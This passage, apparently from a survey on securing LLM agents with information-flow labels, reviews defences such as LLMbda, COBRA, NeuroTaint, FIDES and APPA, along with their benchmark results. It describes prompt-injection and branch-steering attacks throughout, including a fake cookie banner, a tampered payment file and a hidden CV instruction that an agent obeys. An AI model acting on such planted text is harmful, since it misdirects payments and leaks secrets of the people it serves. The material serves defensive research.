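A second theorem shows that deliberately raising the trust in some data can't weaken the protection of secrets. A third shows that the interpreter produces outcomes with the probabilities the theory assigns. Garby and colleagues checked all three in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Because the theorems are about the interpreter that actually calls the model, they rule out the kind of gap Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter.

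The developer still has to label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks. The theory also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, which isn't true of a real mailbox or bank.

### The banking test

To test whether an agent can remain useful under such strict tracking, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first practises on an artificial account, where it can correct its program without affecting the benchmark's actual account, and then runs only the finished program on the actual one. The test covered 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, repeated three times on each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

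Both failures came from a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model had decided in advance to trust the file, and labels can't show which payment request is genuine.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks completed, out of 48 attempts each:

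| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks always on | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Randori scored about as well as CaMeL did without its policy checks, which roughly halve CaMeL's score. But the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference between the two. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can choose to trust certain data. Without that option, Randori's score fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus. Its lead over CaMeL with policy checks is therefore probably due more to looser rules than to better tracking.

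The security result is also less impressive than it looks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool or a file that the plan would never use, so planning in advance is usually enough to stop it. CaMeL without policy checks also blocked nearly all the attacks. The attacks plant instructions to make the agent do something harmful, so the test provides hardly any evidence about secrets that leak through decisions. For those leaks, the case for LLMbda depends on the proof.

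### When untrusted data picks the branch

Decisions can carry untrusted influence as well as secrets. Suppose Ana tells her agent to cancel Friday's review if the project's web page shows a new deadline. CaMeL's planning model writes both branches of the plan before the agent opens the page. Anyone who can edit the page can then get the review cancelled by changing the date, without planting any instruction.

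Foerster and colleagues named this "branch steering". It can happen even under control-flow integrity, which only keeps untrusted data from adding steps to the plan. The theorem for LLMbda is stricter. Under it, the decision to cancel would count as untrusted, and a calendar tool that requires trusted decisions would reject it. The tool would also reject a genuine change of date, so Ana would have to accept the web page as a source or check the date herself.

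Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed because their plans contain dozens of branches, many of them predictable. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step for closing a cookie banner, so an advertisement made to look like one can lead the agent to an attacker's website. A rule about clicks wouldn't help much, since a click can close a banner or confirm a payment.

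*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks such as bank transfers and changes to a patient's dose. In the 74 test set-ups that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 67 times against an agent with no separate planner and 65 times against the screen version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues had developed. Separating the planner from the data made almost no difference here, although neither agent had any rules about data.

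Their own defence, COBRA, has the planning model list which sites, operations and values each branch may use before the agent sees any web page. Software then checks the requests that leave the computer instead of the clicks that cause them. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs.

These limits work only if somebody has described what each website can do. WASP, an older benchmark of attacks on web agents, includes 14 attacks that misuse a site the agent is allowed to visit. All 14 succeeded when COBRA had only the site's address, but COBRA stopped them all when it had a description of the site's operations. The planning model can also get the limits wrong: in a separate check of 30 cases, one set of limits was too strict and one was too loose.

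COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for a branch is true. If Ana has authorised both keeping and cancelling the review, a false date on the web page can still determine which one happens. When authorisation depends on something that only an untrusted page can show, the planner is supposed to ask the user before it starts. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request left out a value the agent needed, such as a delivery address.

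### Estimating influence afterwards

Another approach is to let the agent run and then estimate what influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that reads an agent's log and looks for untrusted sources that affected a sensitive action. For each such action, it first checks whether text from a source reappears in the call, using hidden markers, matching strings and similarity of meaning. If it finds nothing, it prompts a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had been replaced by neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and the rest of the history had stayed the same. If the model judges that the agent would not have made the call, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

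To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios spread evenly across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, content from an untrusted source should reach or influence a sensitive action. In the other 200, the source and the action both occur but are unconnected. Two of them reviewed every scenario before the comparison. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which they used as a detector for comparison, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is a bit unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block risky calls, not explain them afterwards.

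On the 40 implicit flows, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES 17, so asking what would have happened without the source seems to help. But NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where an unrelated source merely dealt with the same topic as the action. Its false-alarm rate may be higher in practice, because Cai and colleagues set a stricter similarity threshold for the harmless scenarios (0.95 instead of the usual 0.60), which somebody auditing an unknown log couldn't do.

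Even a much better score wouldn't be a guarantee. The judging model predicts what the agent would have done, and nobody reruns the agent to check. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, not a measured error rate. NeuroTaint also removes sources one at a time. If two web pages contain the same instruction, the agent would probably still have acted with only one of them present, so the test could clear both.

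A more basic problem for secrets is that the analysis starts only when the agent takes a sensitive action. If Dan earns 45,000 euros and the agent makes no appointment, there is no call to examine, but Cara can learn as much from the empty calendar as she would from an appointment. LLMbda's theorem covers this case because it compares everything that could happen under both salaries, including what a log of a single run would leave out.

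NeuroTaint is more useful for investigating a suspicious action, since it points to the source that probably caused it, but it does so only after the agent has acted. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows NeuroTaint had reported, it marked 179 of the 187 real ones as unsafe and none of the false alarms.

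## Why do labels spread until the system can do little?

Labels that cover decisions as well as data miss fewer leaks, but they also block more actions. That worsens label creep, which can leave an agent hardly able to do anything.

Label creep happens because the join can never loosen a context label. An agent that keeps its conversation or notes also keeps the label.

### Ten steps and one salary file

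Suppose Ana gives a single agent ten steps of work. The agent has one context label, and all its documents are trusted, so only the check on readers matters. It opens the salary file either at step 2 or at step 8, and does everything else in the same order:

| Job | Salary file read at step 2 | Salary file read at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project memo | step 1 | step 1 |
| Read the salary file | step 2 | step 8 |
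| Mail Cara the project deadlines | step 3, blocked | step 2, allowed |
| Ask Cara to book a room | step 4, blocked | step 3, allowed |
| Mail Ben the open tasks | step 5, allowed | step 4, allowed |
| Put the review in the calendar Cara keeps | step 6, blocked | step 5, allowed |
| Save project notes in Ana's folder | step 7, allowed | step 6, allowed |
| Mail Cara the agenda | step 8, blocked | step 7, allowed |
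| Mail Ben the total payroll | step 9, allowed | step 9, allowed |
| Remind Cara of the review | step 10, blocked | step 10, blocked |

The software blocks five of the eight later steps if the agent reads the file at step 2, and one of the two later steps if it reads the file at step 8. None of the blocked messages mentions pay. Only the payroll mail to Ben needs the file, so an agent that read the file and sent that mail last would have no messages blocked.

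The early read also causes problems after the job is over. The project notes are labeled "readers Ana and Ben" in the first case and "readers Ana, Ben and Cara" in the second, although the text may be identical. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores a label with each file and adds it to the context of any later command that reads the file, even in another session. The label covers the whole file, so one sentence about salaries restricts everything else in it.

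Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove the same one-way rule for permissions in *Conflux*. In their design, an action can go ahead only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take it, so reading another person's text can only shrink the set of permitted actions. They therefore propose "exposure planning", in which agents plan the order of their reads.

Suppose an agent must send an email based on one document and make a payment based on another. The first document's author may send email but not make payments, and the second's may make payments but not send email. If the agent reads both documents before acting, it can do neither, because both authors' restrictions then apply. It can send the email if it does so before opening the second document. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt present this kind of order as enough for both actions, but under their own rule the first author's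 restriction still applies when the agent tries to pay. The payment needs a separate context that has never contained the first document. If a single action needs both documents, no order helps.

An agent also has to know in advance what it will need to read. Ana's agent can save the salary file for last only if nothing in the memo requires reading it earlier.

### How much the layout of the agents matters

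Dividing the work among several agents should slow the spread of labels, since each agent has its own context, but labels still travel with the results that agents send each other. Gregory and colleagues simulated this to find out how much a better arrangement of agents can limit the spread before someone has to relax a label.

In most of the simulations, a task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others. The software distributes the calls among five agents and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call gets a high label. When one agent needs another's result, the result takes the shortest route along the links between agents. Every agent that handles it, even just to forward it, joins the result's label to its own and keeps the combined label for the rest of the task, because nothing can lower a label.

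Gregory and colleagues generated over 9,000 random tasks and ran them on several layouts. In a star, all messages go through an orchestrator. In a hierarchy, they go through managers and a supervisor. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, and in a mesh every agent has a link to every other. The measure of loss is

loss = tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one ÷ all tool calls.

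Some of this is unavoidable, because a call that uses sensitive data has to carry its label. To isolate the effect of the layout, Gregory and colleagues subtract the loss in an ideal layout for the same task, which links exactly those agents that need each other's results:

avoidable loss = loss in this layout − loss in the ideal layout.

With four sensitive calls, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout.

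The star does worst because its orchestrator collects labels and passes them on. Suppose Ana's salary agent sends a total to a budget agent through the orchestrator. The orchestrator then has the high label, and when it forwards the project memo to the mail agent, the mail agent gets the label too. If the salary agent could write to the budget agent directly, the mail agent's label would stay low. The star is the usual layout when an orchestrator hands out subtasks.

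Still, 5 points is small. The four sensitive calls themselves count as lost, so every layout loses at least 20% of the 20 calls, and the choice of layout adds only a little more. The avoidable loss grew, however, as tasks got longer.

Denser layouts, meaning those with a larger share of all possible links, had lower loss. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, which is very strong but comes from only nine layouts. Loss was higher in layouts where messages had to cross more links on average.

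Using more agents helped, because each extra context gives another chance to contain a label. Grouping the sensitive tools also helped, for example by giving a single banking agent all access to financial data. Grouping lowered the total loss in every layout, but it helped the ideal layout most, so the avoidable loss in the star and similar layouts rose.

The drawback of a mesh is that it has more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190, while a star with 20 agents around an orchestrator has 20. Gregory and colleagues suggest random networks with fewer links as a compromise, since some came close to the mesh's results.

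The simulation contains no language model, and its tasks are random graphs, so it can't predict how many real tasks would fail. It counts every call under a high label as a loss, whether or not a check would block the call. For example, it would count the payroll mail from Ana's agent to Ben as lost, although that mail is allowed. The simulated orchestrator also takes on the label of everything it forwards, whereas one that forwards sealed variables, as in multi-CaMeL, would not. The results are therefore better for comparing layouts than for estimating how much labels would limit a real system. Gregory and colleagues deliberately left out declassification and conclude that no layout can replace it.

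A cruder way to reduce label creep is to use fewer labels. Dai and colleagues cut SafeFlow's labels from seven to four. The attack success rate rose by more than 9 percentage points, to 22.1%, and the agents completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

The safe rule assumes that everything in a model's context influenced its answer, which is usually right for a single call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% to 14% of the inputs to model calls in open-source programs didn't reach the output, for instance because the model ignored them or refused the request. The rule probably does worse over a long run, where old documents pile up. When Cai and colleagues used FIDES as a detector, it raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios in which untrusted data was present but never reached the sensitive action.

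Permissive propagation means keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, it works like this:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents in its context.
2. The software picks a less restrictive label and sets aside every document whose label doesn't allow it. It then measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the remaining documents.
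3. If the answer is almost as likely as before, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents only. The software returns this answer with the less restrictive label and throws the first one away.

"Almost as likely" has a precise meaning. If the model gives the n tokens of the answer the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the answer's perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n),

which is 1 for an answer the model is certain of and higher for a more surprising one. The software accepts the smaller set of documents if perplexity rises by no more than a tolerance λ.

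Suppose Ana's agent has read the salary file and the memo, and must email Cara about the deadlines. The answer might have a perplexity of 1.2 with both documents and 1.3 with the memo alone. If λ is 0.2, the software accepts the memo alone, the model writes the email again without the salary file, and the email can go to Cara. If Ana had asked for the total payroll, the perplexity without the salary file would be far higher, and the restrictive label would stay.

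This is safe because the model writes the answer again. If the software wrongly marks the salary file as irrelevant, the model writes the new mail without that file, so the mail may be incomplete or wrong but can't reveal a salary. This holds even if a document contains a prompt injection, because the software removes the document before the model writes the final answer.

One small gap remains because the software uses the first answer, which may depend on the salary file, to choose the second answer's label. Whether Cara receives a mail can therefore depend on a salary, which is an implicit flow like Dan's appointment.

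Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, using models from the Llama 2 family:

- In a set of invented personal records, each question came with 14 documents, which can form 16,384 different subsets. The method found exactly the right subsets for 86% of the questions, while asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for only 13%.
- In a set of news articles, a less restrictive label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions. The smaller model found it in 57% of these cases. But when the method did relax a label, it had left out an article that the answer needed 23% of the time.
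- In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

Each misjudgment of influence counted in the 23% means that the model writes its final answer without something it needed. In the agent conversations, rewriting hardly changed the quality of the answers when the removed document was unnecessary, but when the document was necessary, the score for text overlap with the reference fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

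These tests are small and the models are old. In the first two sets, the software also started from a correct reference answer rather than the model's own output. The method needs one or two extra model calls when the labels are just "trusted" and "untrusted", but with lists of readers the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting material that stops the software from finding a better label. That wouldn't leak anything, but it would bring back label creep. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could use permissive propagation, but they left it out for simplicity.

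### Dropping labels without writing the answer again

Sightline saves the second answer by looking at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. They also prove that faint attention doesn't show that an input was unimportant, because a model can give little attention to an input that decides the answer. It can also give a lot of attention to an input it never uses.

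Sightline therefore relies on statistics. It learns from example calls which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets a threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real flows. With that share set to 1%, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and took at most 0.2 seconds per call.

Xu and colleagues also tested it on 120 steps from an agent under attack in AgentDojo. With a limit of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows. When they combined it with a rule that blocks consequential actions based on untrusted data, none of the 34 attack calls got through.

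A mistake does more harm here than in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. Sightline keeps the original answer and removes a label from it, so if it misses the influence of the salary file, a mail that contains a salary can go to Cara. The limit on misses is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker has good reason to write text that doesn't resemble them. The 34 attack calls don't test this, because they came from an existing benchmark and nobody wrote them to fool Sightline.

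Permissive propagation with a rewritten answer keeps most of the guarantee that makes labels attractive, while Sightline gives up some of it for speed. Sightline seems better suited to finding likely flows in a large program than to protecting salary data.

### Labels that record an amount

Under all these methods, an input either passes its label on or doesn't. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, suggests replacing these labels with graded ones, which would record how much information an output carries about each input. Ana's project notes might then have a tiny amount of "salary file" and a large amount of "memo", and a rule could ignore amounts below some limit. The paper also suggests measuring an input's influence by removing or changing it, and tracing how information moves inside the model. It proposes all of these as research directions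 and tests none of them.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, had already built something close to a graded label. Their software nudges the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how far the probabilities of the next token move. If the probabilities hardly change, little information flows from the passage to the output. The measure is

flow = ½ · Σ log(1 + τ · λᵢ),

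where τ is the size of the nudge and each λᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to a nudge in one direction.

In one GIF example, an agent screens a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. An ordinary label would mark the recommendation as untrusted whenever the agent had read a CV, whereas GIF's measurements show that the hidden instruction had the most influence on it.

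Štorek and colleagues prove that the measure doesn't underestimate the true flow, but their proof holds only in the limit of very small nudges. Ana needs to know whether the output would differ if Dan earned 45,000 euros instead of 35,000, and a difference of 10,000 euros isn't a small nudge.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem with confident answers. The signal that GIF uses shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token the model chose. If the agent is 99.9% sure when it answers "yes" to "Does Dan earn less than 40,000 euros?", the factor is 0.001. The measured flow can then be close to zero, even though the answer reveals exactly what Ana wants to protect. When Xu and colleagues set GIF to miss about 1% of the real flows, it removed at most about 12% of the unnecessary labels. They tested their own version of GIF, but the problem with confident answers follows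 from the mathematics.

Graded labels also need a limit, and nobody has a principled way of choosing one. Small amounts of information add up, as they do with yes-or-no decisions, so an agent could stay below the limit at every step and still reveal the whole file over a long job. GIF may be more useful for showing a reviewer which passages to check. In one test, a small model that judged only the passages GIF picked out did about as well as GPT-5.5 judging the whole record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

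### Does creep make labels impractical for agents?

Some researchers think labels do spread until the system can do little, at least for now. Christodorescu and colleagues write that if every output takes the labels of all its inputs, every piece of data ends up with the label "everything", which defeats the purpose of tracking. Štorek and colleagues likewise say that cautious labelling taints nearly everything that comes later. In AgentDojo tests of an agent with a single context label, switching on the checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed, which supports their view.

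Kolluri and colleagues agree that the context label can soon become too restrictive, but they treat this mainly as a planning problem. Most agents are blocked by the rules because they plan without access to them. Prudentia gives its planning model the rules, and before the model opens a hidden variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia's successful runs needed about 19 human approvals in total, compared with 37 for FIDES.

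On the web benchmark WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and no attack succeeded. These tasks were easy for it because the user asked only for a comment or an upvote, and the agent can do either without reading what strangers have written.

Planning delays the spread of labels but can't reverse it. Once Prudentia opens one untrusted variable that nobody has vouched for, the context is labeled "untrusted". Hiding the other untrusted variables no longer helps, so Prudentia opens them all. When a subagent returns a sealed result, as in *Language-Based Agent Control*, its parent avoids the label only until it opens that result.

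The two sides are largely describing different systems. For one long-running agent with a single context label and a memory, creep probably does make labels impractical, as Ana's ten steps suggest. Creep is much less serious for a system that hides data in variables, gives each subtask a fresh context and opens restricted files late, though how much less depends on the work. For example, Cara's deadlines don't depend on the salary file, so good planning can keep that file's label off every message about them.

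The total payroll is different because the salary file did determine the number, so the label is correct. If Ana wants Cara to have that figure, no order of steps, layout of agents or measure of influence will get it past the check. The mail can go out only if someone authorized to release the figure does so.

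## Who may lift a restriction, and on what grounds?

Suppose Cara is preparing a budget, and Ana wants to give her the average salary but no individual salaries. The software computes the average from a file that only Ana and Ben may read, so the average gets the same label and the email to Cara is blocked. Ana needs declassification, the deliberate relaxation of a confidentiality label. Endorsement is the equivalent for trust. If Ana wants her agent to work through a to-do list that arrived in an untrusted email, someone must first raise the trust given to that email.

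Many systems would be useless without such exceptions. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) also uses an average salary as an example, along with a password check. Strict noninterference would forbid both. Even a failed login tells an attacker that one string isn't the password. But any exception risks letting someone extract more than its author meant to release.

### What, who, where and when

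Sabelfeld and Sands sort the research on declassification by four questions: what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system and when.

The "what" has a precise form. If f₁ and f₂ are two possible salary files, releasing only the average means that

if average(f₁) = average(f₂), then Cara sees the same thing in both cases.

This is noninterference restricted to files that agree on the released figure. It rules out a program that overwrites every salary with Dan's and then releases the "average". Two files can have the same average but different salaries for Dan, so the program would show Cara different results.

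The condition does not limit what Cara can work out from the average itself. In a department of one, the average is that person's salary. She can also combine averages. If five employees earn 41,000 euros on average, and the average falls to 40,000 when Dan joins, then Dan earns 6 × 40,000 − 5 × 41,000 = 35,000 euros.

The other three questions help to close such gaps:

| Question | A possible rule for the average | What could happen without it |
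|---|---|---|
| What? | only the average, over at least ten people | the mail lists individual salaries |
| Who? | only Ana may order the release | somebody else requests averages for groups they have chosen |
| Where? | only the payroll program may release it | another tool releases a figure that nobody has checked |
| When? | once a year, after the pay review | Cara gets a new average whenever somebody joins or leaves |

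A rule about what information may be released doesn't settle who may control the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop record at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The rule doesn't limit who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different digits at each purchase and collect the whole number.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, answers most of these questions with a release that works only once. It applies to one agent, one destination, one exact message and particular versions of the source data. If the salary file changed after Ana approved the average, her approval would no longer count. The design cannot control what Cara does with the figure after she receives it.

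### Labels with owners

A list of readers doesn't record who may change the list. Ben may read the salary file, but that shouldn't entitle him to show it to Cara. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, therefore give each label one or more owners, each with a separate list of readers. Suppose the average covers salaries from Ana's file and bonuses from a file that Ben owns. Its label is

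{Ana: Ana, Ben; Ben: Ana, Ben},

where the name before each colon is the owner. Only people on every owner's list may read the data. Ana can add Cara to her own list, which gives

{Ana: Ana, Ben, Cara; Ben: Ana, Ben}.

The two lists still have only Ana and Ben in common, so Cara can't read the average until Ben adds her too. No central administrator has to decide, and neither owner can give away the other's data. If the software merged the two lists into one, it would lose the record of who set which restriction.

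Software can also act with an owner's authority, and Myers and Liskov try to give that authority only to small programs. In their bank example, the bank and its customers each own their own data. One small component has the authority of both and uses it to add a customer's deposit to the bank's private record of its total assets. The rest of the bank's software can't release a customer's data.

Unlike a small component, an agent usually acts with all of its user's authority, so an ownership check would pass even if a planted instruction had led the agent to request the release.

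### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001, addresses this problem. It requires that an attacker can affect neither what a system releases nor whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a program like this one, where `z` is secret and `y` is public:

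```
if x:
    y = declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` can control whether the release happens, and one who can get a different secret copied into `z` can control which secret is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither. Interfering with a robust system teaches an attacker no more than watching it would, so a reviewer only has to check the releases that happen when nobody attacks.

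Suppose Ana's agent reads the project's web page before it prepares the average. A sentence planted there might cause the model to compute the average for Dan's department, where Dan is the only employee. The author of the web page would then have chosen what to release. A model that has read untrusted text therefore shouldn't decide on a release, even if its reasons seem sensible. It can propose one, but the proposal is untrusted, like everything else the model writes.

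FIDES can enforce a version of this rule. If a developer requires both of its checks, it will always block the mail to Cara, because she isn't a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues point out that a developer can instead require only that the decision to send the mail and all the arguments be trusted. If Ana writes "mail Cara the average salary" and the planning model has read nothing else, the software treats the release as intentional. If the mail also draws on the web page, the software blocks it because its text is untrusted.

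Robustness protects against attackers but not mistakes, so the rule depends on the planning model understanding Ana's request. If the model misread it and attached the whole salary file, the rule would still let the mail through, since the file and the decision are both trusted.

Alternatively, a second model can judge the release. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and approves the message only if it is unrelated to the records. This would help with label creep, since the agent could still send an email about deadlines after reading the salary file. It would still block the average salary, which is related to the records. The agent may also have written the proposed message under an attacker's influence, so planted text could still reach the second model.

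*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the decision to ordinary code. A model may propose a value, such as a file path or a time interval, but trusted code converts it to a standard form, checks it against the policy and releases it for one field of one kind of action. Natural-language explanations stay untrusted, so an agent can't obtain a release by arguing for it. For Ana, such code might accept the proposal "average, all staff" and reject "average, Dan's department".

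*Agent libOS* also lets a model block a release or pass it to somebody else, but the model's approval is never enough to let data out. This seems right, because a mistaken approval can't be undone, whereas a mistaken refusal causes some inconvenience.

### Raising trust without exposing secrets

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that full robustness is often too strict, because many useful programs have to let outside data influence what they do. They therefore add endorsement, which marks particular untrusted data as trusted.

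LLMbda, the programming language for agents by Garby and colleagues, has an explicit `endorse` command for lifting a restriction. Suppose Ana tells her agent to pay a bill stored in an untrusted file. The payment tool accepts only trusted account numbers, so the program endorses the number from the file before passing it to the tool. A reviewer can find every such exception by searching the program for `endorse`.

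The command changes only the part of the label that records trust. If the file is also secret, the account number stays secret. Garby and colleagues prove that their noninterference theorem still holds for an observer who considers only the confidentiality part of each label. It holds whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. With the two parts swapped, the same proof would cover declassification, so a program could relax confidentiality without weakening the guarantee about trust.

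The theorem doesn't show that an endorsement was wise. For example, an attacker might get a model to write code that endorses the attacker's own data. LLMbda prevents the simplest version of this, because the result of `endorse` can't be more trusted than the point in the program where the command runs. If a program runs code that a model wrote after reading the web page, any `endorse` in that code has no effect.

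That protection fails if an earlier step has already endorsed the page, because the generated code then counts as trusted and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter command that permanently marks every value it endorses and cannot endorse a marked value again. Generated code could be restricted to this command. They haven't yet defined precisely what the restriction guarantees.

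Checking labels cannot establish that the account number in the file is the right one. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the number rests on Ana's delegation, because she asked the agent to pay the bill in that file. The two successful attacks on their banking agent exploited this trust by replacing the file's contents.

### Releasing only a small answer

An account number has to cross the boundary in full, but a much smaller answer is often enough. Cara might need to know only which of eight bands the average salary falls into. That answer carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The fixed answer forms in FIDES rely on this limit, so a rule can allow such an answer where it would block free text.

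An answer with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits, so ten such answers carry at most 30. Eight well-chosen questions, which can yield 24 bits, are enough to determine any salary up to 100,000 euros to the cent. A system that relies on small answers therefore needs a running total of the bits released over the whole job. If several subagents ask questions about the same file, they have to share that total, like the counter for Ana's 500-euro budget.

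Counting the bits in an answer does not show whether the answer is true. Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent could have a quarantined model read an email and pick one of three tasks: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email. The choice carries less than two bits, but the email's sender may be able to make the model pick "forward". Costa and colleagues also argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. This is right for new instructions, but a false "yes" to "Has the security review approved this?" can do as much damage as an injected command.

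A small answer can also be harmful because it is true. A yes or no answer to whether Dan is on sick leave reveals only one bit, but that may be the only thing in his file he wants to keep private.

Developers should therefore write the list of answers before any model reads the document, and include only answers they would accept if an attacker chose among them. Garby and colleagues show how to enforce such a list in LLMbda. The program endorses a value only if it is on a fixed list. Any other value stays untrusted, so tools that require trusted data reject it.

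### Ways out of a refusal

Most of the systems so far block a call that breaks a rule, and the agent has to find another way or give up. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tells the agent which permitted steps could get the call through. Kravchenko's contact address is at a company, Archestra, so the work has a commercial affiliation.

Like Ana's labels, APPA's contain a list of readers and a level of trust. Before each call, the software works out what the label would be afterwards. This catches tools that read and send in a single step. For example, a tool that emails a confidential legal packet may start from a harmless context, so a check on the current label would let it run.

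Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a mail fails the check on readers, gathering more information can never help, because each new document can only shorten the list of permitted readers or leave it unchanged. Even if Ana's agent finds a company policy that allows employees to share average salaries, reading it won't add Cara to the list. Somebody with authority, or code that acts for them, has to apply the policy.

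APPA offers four main ways forward:

- An authority can approve one exact call. The software fixes the recipient and the text, and the authority approves or refuses that version. The authority can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and a written mandate limits what it may approve. An approval works once and doesn't change any label, so a second mail to Cara needs a second approval.
- A registered sanitizer can turn restricted data into something less restricted, for instance by removing personal details. Ana's company could register a program that returns only the average for groups of ten or more. If the agent receives that figure instead of the file, its context doesn't take on the file's restriction.
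- Unlabelled data can get a label when a check first needs one. Until then, the software treats its label as unknown. A registered classifier then assigns a label, but never a more permissive one than a ceiling set in advance. A classifier that makes a mistake can still let something through, up to that ceiling.
- A child branch can do the reading. The branch starts with a copy of the agent's conversation and label, reads the untrusted page and returns only a form that the parent fixed beforehand. The form may contain numbers within a range or items from a list, but no free text.

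In one example, a support agent needs information from a public bug report. A child agent reads the report and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name. The software then discards the child's conversation, along with any planted instructions in it. An attacker can still choose a false severity, so the company has to decide separately whether to trust the returned values. Discarding the conversation also doesn't undo anything the child did, such as sending a message.

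A branch can avoid the restriction only if it is created before the risky read. If Ana's agent has already read the raw salary file, any child it creates inherits the restriction, and the mail to Cara needs approval. Approvals don't pass between parent and child in either direction. This prevents a subagent from using Ana's approval for a different message, though she may have to approve more often.

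### How well APPA works

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks with attacks on an agent's memory, actions and data. Bench-Corp, which they wrote themselves, has 20 office scenarios, such as sending a summary of a complaint without revealing who made it. Half the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agents to follow instructions found in documents.

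| | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with APPA, depending on model and prompt | 64.2–76.7% | 87–91% |
| Successful attacks with APPA | 0 of 720 runs | 0 of 600 runs |

Across a total of 1,320 protected runs, no attack succeeded. With enforcement off, between 30% and 39.5% of attacks succeeded on Bench-Corp, depending on the set-up.

With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the suggested ways out of a refusal. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so blocking alone was enough for security on this benchmark. The recovery steps let the agent complete more tasks.

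The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. Kravchenko and colleagues also designed Bench-Corp around the features of their own system. They configured two versions of FIDES that did much worse on it, but those versions' rules couldn't express several things the tasks required, such as an exact list of recipients. On AgentThreatBench, one of these versions completed more tasks than APPA with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash under the ordinary prompt (72.5% against 64.2%), though one attack in 120 runs succeeded.

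A separate test shows why it matters to record exact recipients. APPA's agents completed 24 of the 30 deliveries that the rules allowed and none of the 30 that the rules forbade. Both versions of FIDES blocked all 60 because their rules didn't record who could receive each document.

### Asking a person less often

An approval helps only if the person giving it reads the request. Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia partly to reduce the number of requests. It is a version of FIDES whose planning model receives the labels and rules.

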